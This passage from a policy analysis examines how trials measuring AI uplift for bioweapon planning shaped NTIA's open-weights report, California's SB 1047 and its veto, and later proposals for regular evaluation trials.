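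Meta (2024) also based its discussion of marginal risk on the paper, without mentioning the trials. Its main example was phishing. It argued that criminals do not need a language model to write a deceptive email. Meta thought it was too early for the government to require particular tests while researchers disagreed about how to measure the risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, also relied on the marginal-risk paper when it called for clearer evidence about biological and other weapons before the government imposed "broad restrictions on access to foundation models".

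These commenters argued that nobody had shown a danger, a weaker claim than that researchers had looked for one and failed to find it. The weaker claim was easier to defend because relying on the trials would have meant addressing their small samples and the dispute over OpenAI's statistics. Walsh had described those problems on 18 March, nine days before the date on these comments, and had advised policymakers to treat the two trials as a starting point for better research.

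Some arguments for restriction did not depend on biology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), which studies the dangers of AI more capable than people, wrote mainly about losing control of powerful autonomous systems, and a trial of attack planning has little bearing on that. RAND's report could even support a call for early regulation, because Mouton and colleagues had left open whether the next generation of models could plan an attack.

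### How NTIA used the RAND study

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, weighed three approaches: restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring, explaining in its *Recommendations* that the evidence did not show that restrictions were "currently appropriate, nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It added that a ban would make it harder to gather the missing evidence.

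NTIA's chapter on weapons, *Public Safety*, cites the RAND study five times, but never for its null result. It does not cite OpenAI's trial, and it gives no source for its firmest statement about uplift.

| NTIA's claim | Cites RAND? | What the RAND trial can show about it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and officials may find it hard to monitor modified open models | Yes | Nothing, as it did not test this |
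| Chatbots can give out information useful for weapons, and further training could make this worse | Yes | The first part only, as it tested no models with further training |
| It is unclear how much open models add to closed models and search engines | Yes | Something about search engines, nothing about open against closed |
| Earlier tests may not cover all the relevant models | Yes | It supports this, as it tested only two |
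| Making a pathogen takes expertise and laboratory equipment | Yes | Nothing direct, as teams only wrote plans |
| No current model offers uplift over public information | No | Only that two models from 2023 gave no large benefit in planning |

The last claim reads, "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks". Its footnote contains no evidence for this, only a possible counterexample, Google's protein-folding system AlphaFold. The claim also conflicts with another passage in the same chapter, where NTIA calls the comparison with search engines unclear.

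"Unclear" was the better description, because by July 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported small gains of uncertain significance. Researchers had tested only a handful of models, and only on written tasks. NTIA did warn in its next sentence that later models might be dangerous, particularly those better at reasoning in several steps. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model better at this kind of reasoning, less than two months later.

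The error made little difference to the recommendation, which NTIA justified by uncertainty in both directions. It proposed that the government choose warning signs for each risk, decide in advance what level of each would call for action, and consider intervening when a model reached that level. Leading closed models would serve as an early warning, since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway" and wrote that restrictions would work best if imposed before an ability appeared in any open model.

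NTIA admitted two weaknesses in this plan. The government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. The agency also warned that without better research, evidence that justified a restriction might arrive only after someone had developed or released the dangerous model.

### California's SB 1047

The California debate was more directly about future models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3 model, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are lower. So the bill probably would not have covered any of the models tested in the trials published by then.

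The bill would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, and hire outside auditors each year from 2026. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

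The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This was a marginal-risk test, though not quite the same as the one used in an uplift trial. If a chatbot gave people only public information but explained it so well that many more of them succeeded, an uplift study would measure the improvement, but a court might have decided that the harm was excluded.

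Opponents of the bill included Google, Meta and OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Many of their objections did not depend on what the trials found. Li feared damage to open-source software and academic research, and OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. But the members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill lacked a sound basis in evidence and focused on hypothetical catastrophes at the expense of demonstrated harms such as deepfakes and discrimination.

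The trials gave this argument some support, because they had failed to confirm the strongest claims about the chatbots of 2023. But they could not show that the larger models covered by the bill would be safe. Supporters of the bill, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, based their case on the next generation of AI, so a null result for older models weakened it only indirectly. Anthropic, which had asked for changes to the bill, concluded after the final amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

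Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he accepted that California might need its own law, but wrote that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He did not cite the RAND or OpenAI trials, or any other uplift study. He mainly objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

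Newsom wanted evidence about which models were risky and in what settings, so his veto should not be described as a finding that chatbots had been tested and were safe. NTIA had already illustrated why size is a poor guide by noting that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperformed a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

### From no measured uplift to no restriction

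None of these documents sets out the full argument from the null results to a policy, but it would run as follows.

1. The government should restrict a model only if it adds substantially to the risk from existing tools and information.
2. Controlled trials found no significant uplift from the models they tested.
3. Those models therefore do not add substantially to the risk.
4. The government should therefore not restrict models of this kind.

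The step from 2 to 3 works only if the trials could have detected a large effect. RAND's trial could have detected a model that turned poor plans into good ones, but not one that fixed only a flaw or two. The step from 3 to 4 depends on what "models of this kind" means. A law takes months or years to pass and then applies to models that nobody has built yet, so evidence about GPT-4 cannot settle whether the law is needed.

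People who favour restrictions on open weights also dispute the first premise, because a release cannot be undone. There was little disagreement about that fact. Kapoor and colleagues listed irreversibility among the distinctive properties of open models, NTIA accepted it, and Meta knew of no technical way to regain control that would hold against a determined and capable opponent.

It takes less evidence of danger to justify delaying a release that can't be reversed. Suppose that a six-month delay would cost the public $1 billion in lost benefits, that releasing a dangerous model would do $200 billion of harm, and that the delay would give testers time to find the danger. For an open-weight model, the delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.5%. For a closed model whose developer could prevent nine tenths of the harm by tightening safeguards after release,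 the chance would have to be above 5%.

In this example, a trial can still change the decision if it is likely enough to detect a real danger. Someone who starts with a 1% estimate of danger should lower it only to about 0.7% after a null result from a trial with a 36% chance of detecting the danger, so delaying the open release would still make sense. If the trial had a 90% chance of detecting it, a null result should lower the estimate to about 0.1%, and the release should go ahead.

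Defenders of openness replied that open and closed models differed less than they seemed to. Meta pointed out that thieves or careless employees could release a closed model's weights too. CDT cited experiments in which researchers had undone the safeguards of both closed and open models. But CDT also noted that a closed developer can still act after someone misuses its model. The company that ran a voice generator blocked a user who had imitated President Biden in calls to voters, which it could not have done if the user had been running a downloaded copy.

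### The case against legislating on speculation

Peppin and colleagues objected in December 2024 that if irreversibility and future models were enough to justify a law, a legislature could restrict almost any technology by imagining a more dangerous version of it. Their review concluded that popular concerns about AI and biology were "not supported by the available scientific evidence", and they quoted Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They wanted policy to focus on better threat models and experiments, and they opposed mandating assessments that lacked rigour, which can burden developers without informing the public about the danger.

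They called it irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to biological risk, and described the harm as a future risk rather than an immediate threat. They also thought regulators should pay more attention to specialised biological models than to chatbots in general.

The review's summary of the trials was firmer than the evidence allowed. The caption to its table states that every study with an internet comparison found a "non-significant increase in risk", but the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND's teams had scored slightly lower with a model. The table also omits OpenAI's GPT-4o trial, in which novices seem to have done much better with the model. The review was not independent of the earlier marginal-risk paper, since Kapoor and Bommasani worked on both. Several of the review's other authors worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which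 release open-weight models.

They also quoted a federal advisory body, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which had concluded in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon" because they offered no information beyond what was already on the internet. That reasoning does not address Gopal and colleagues' argument that a chatbot can make public information easier to use.

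The objection that the risks are speculative is a good argument against banning models because of a forecast. Experts' later forecasts about AI and biology were badly wrong in both directions, which should make legislators wary of relying on them. The objection is less persuasive against requiring developers to test their models and publish the results, because those requirements would produce better evidence. The two sides agreed more on this than their conclusions suggest. The commenters from Stanford wanted public money for risk research and were open to disclosure requirements, and NTIA wanted the government to require audits where appropriate. SB 1047 combined duties to test and report with a prohibition on releasing risky models, and much stronger evidence was needed to justify the prohibition than the duties.

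### Lessons from the Active Site trial

By 2026, lawmakers had a laboratory result to consider as well. In the account METR published that February, Luca Righetti, who co-authored the Active Site trial, drew several lessons for policy, the main one about timing. Companies typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, which is far too little time for a trial. Righetti therefore proposed separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Their results would show how far to trust the quicker benchmark tests that companies can run on every new model in between.

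The cost is modest by industry standards. Active Site spent $1.9 million on its trial, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Two such trials a year would cost about $4 million, and AI companies could fund them jointly, or a government institute could. Righetti considered skilled staff, especially people who can run such a complicated operation, a bigger constraint than money. But trials of this size would still miss moderate effects, and studies of whether AI helps expert teams would be harder to design and staff.

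Righetti also advised companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, and to consider in advance which results would make them essential. The filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Deploying filters early also gives developers time to reduce false alarms, which matter more as scientists come to rely on the models. This advice answers part of the 2024 dispute, because a company can prepare for a danger without first proving it exists.

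The proposal does not solve the problem of open weights, as Righetti acknowledged. It assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, which may make a few months of higher risk tolerable. For open-weight models, NTIA's runway would have to be long enough for a trial of the leading closed models to finish before open models catch up. If open models are as close behind in biology as on cyber tasks, where the gap is four to seven months, a trial on Active Site's timetable would finish too late.

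Righetti did not connect these lessons to any particular bill. Newsom signed California's next AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, about five months before the trial's results appeared, so the law could not have drawn on them. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and to report serious safety incidents. It does not require them to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so it does not specify how much uplift would justify stopping a release.
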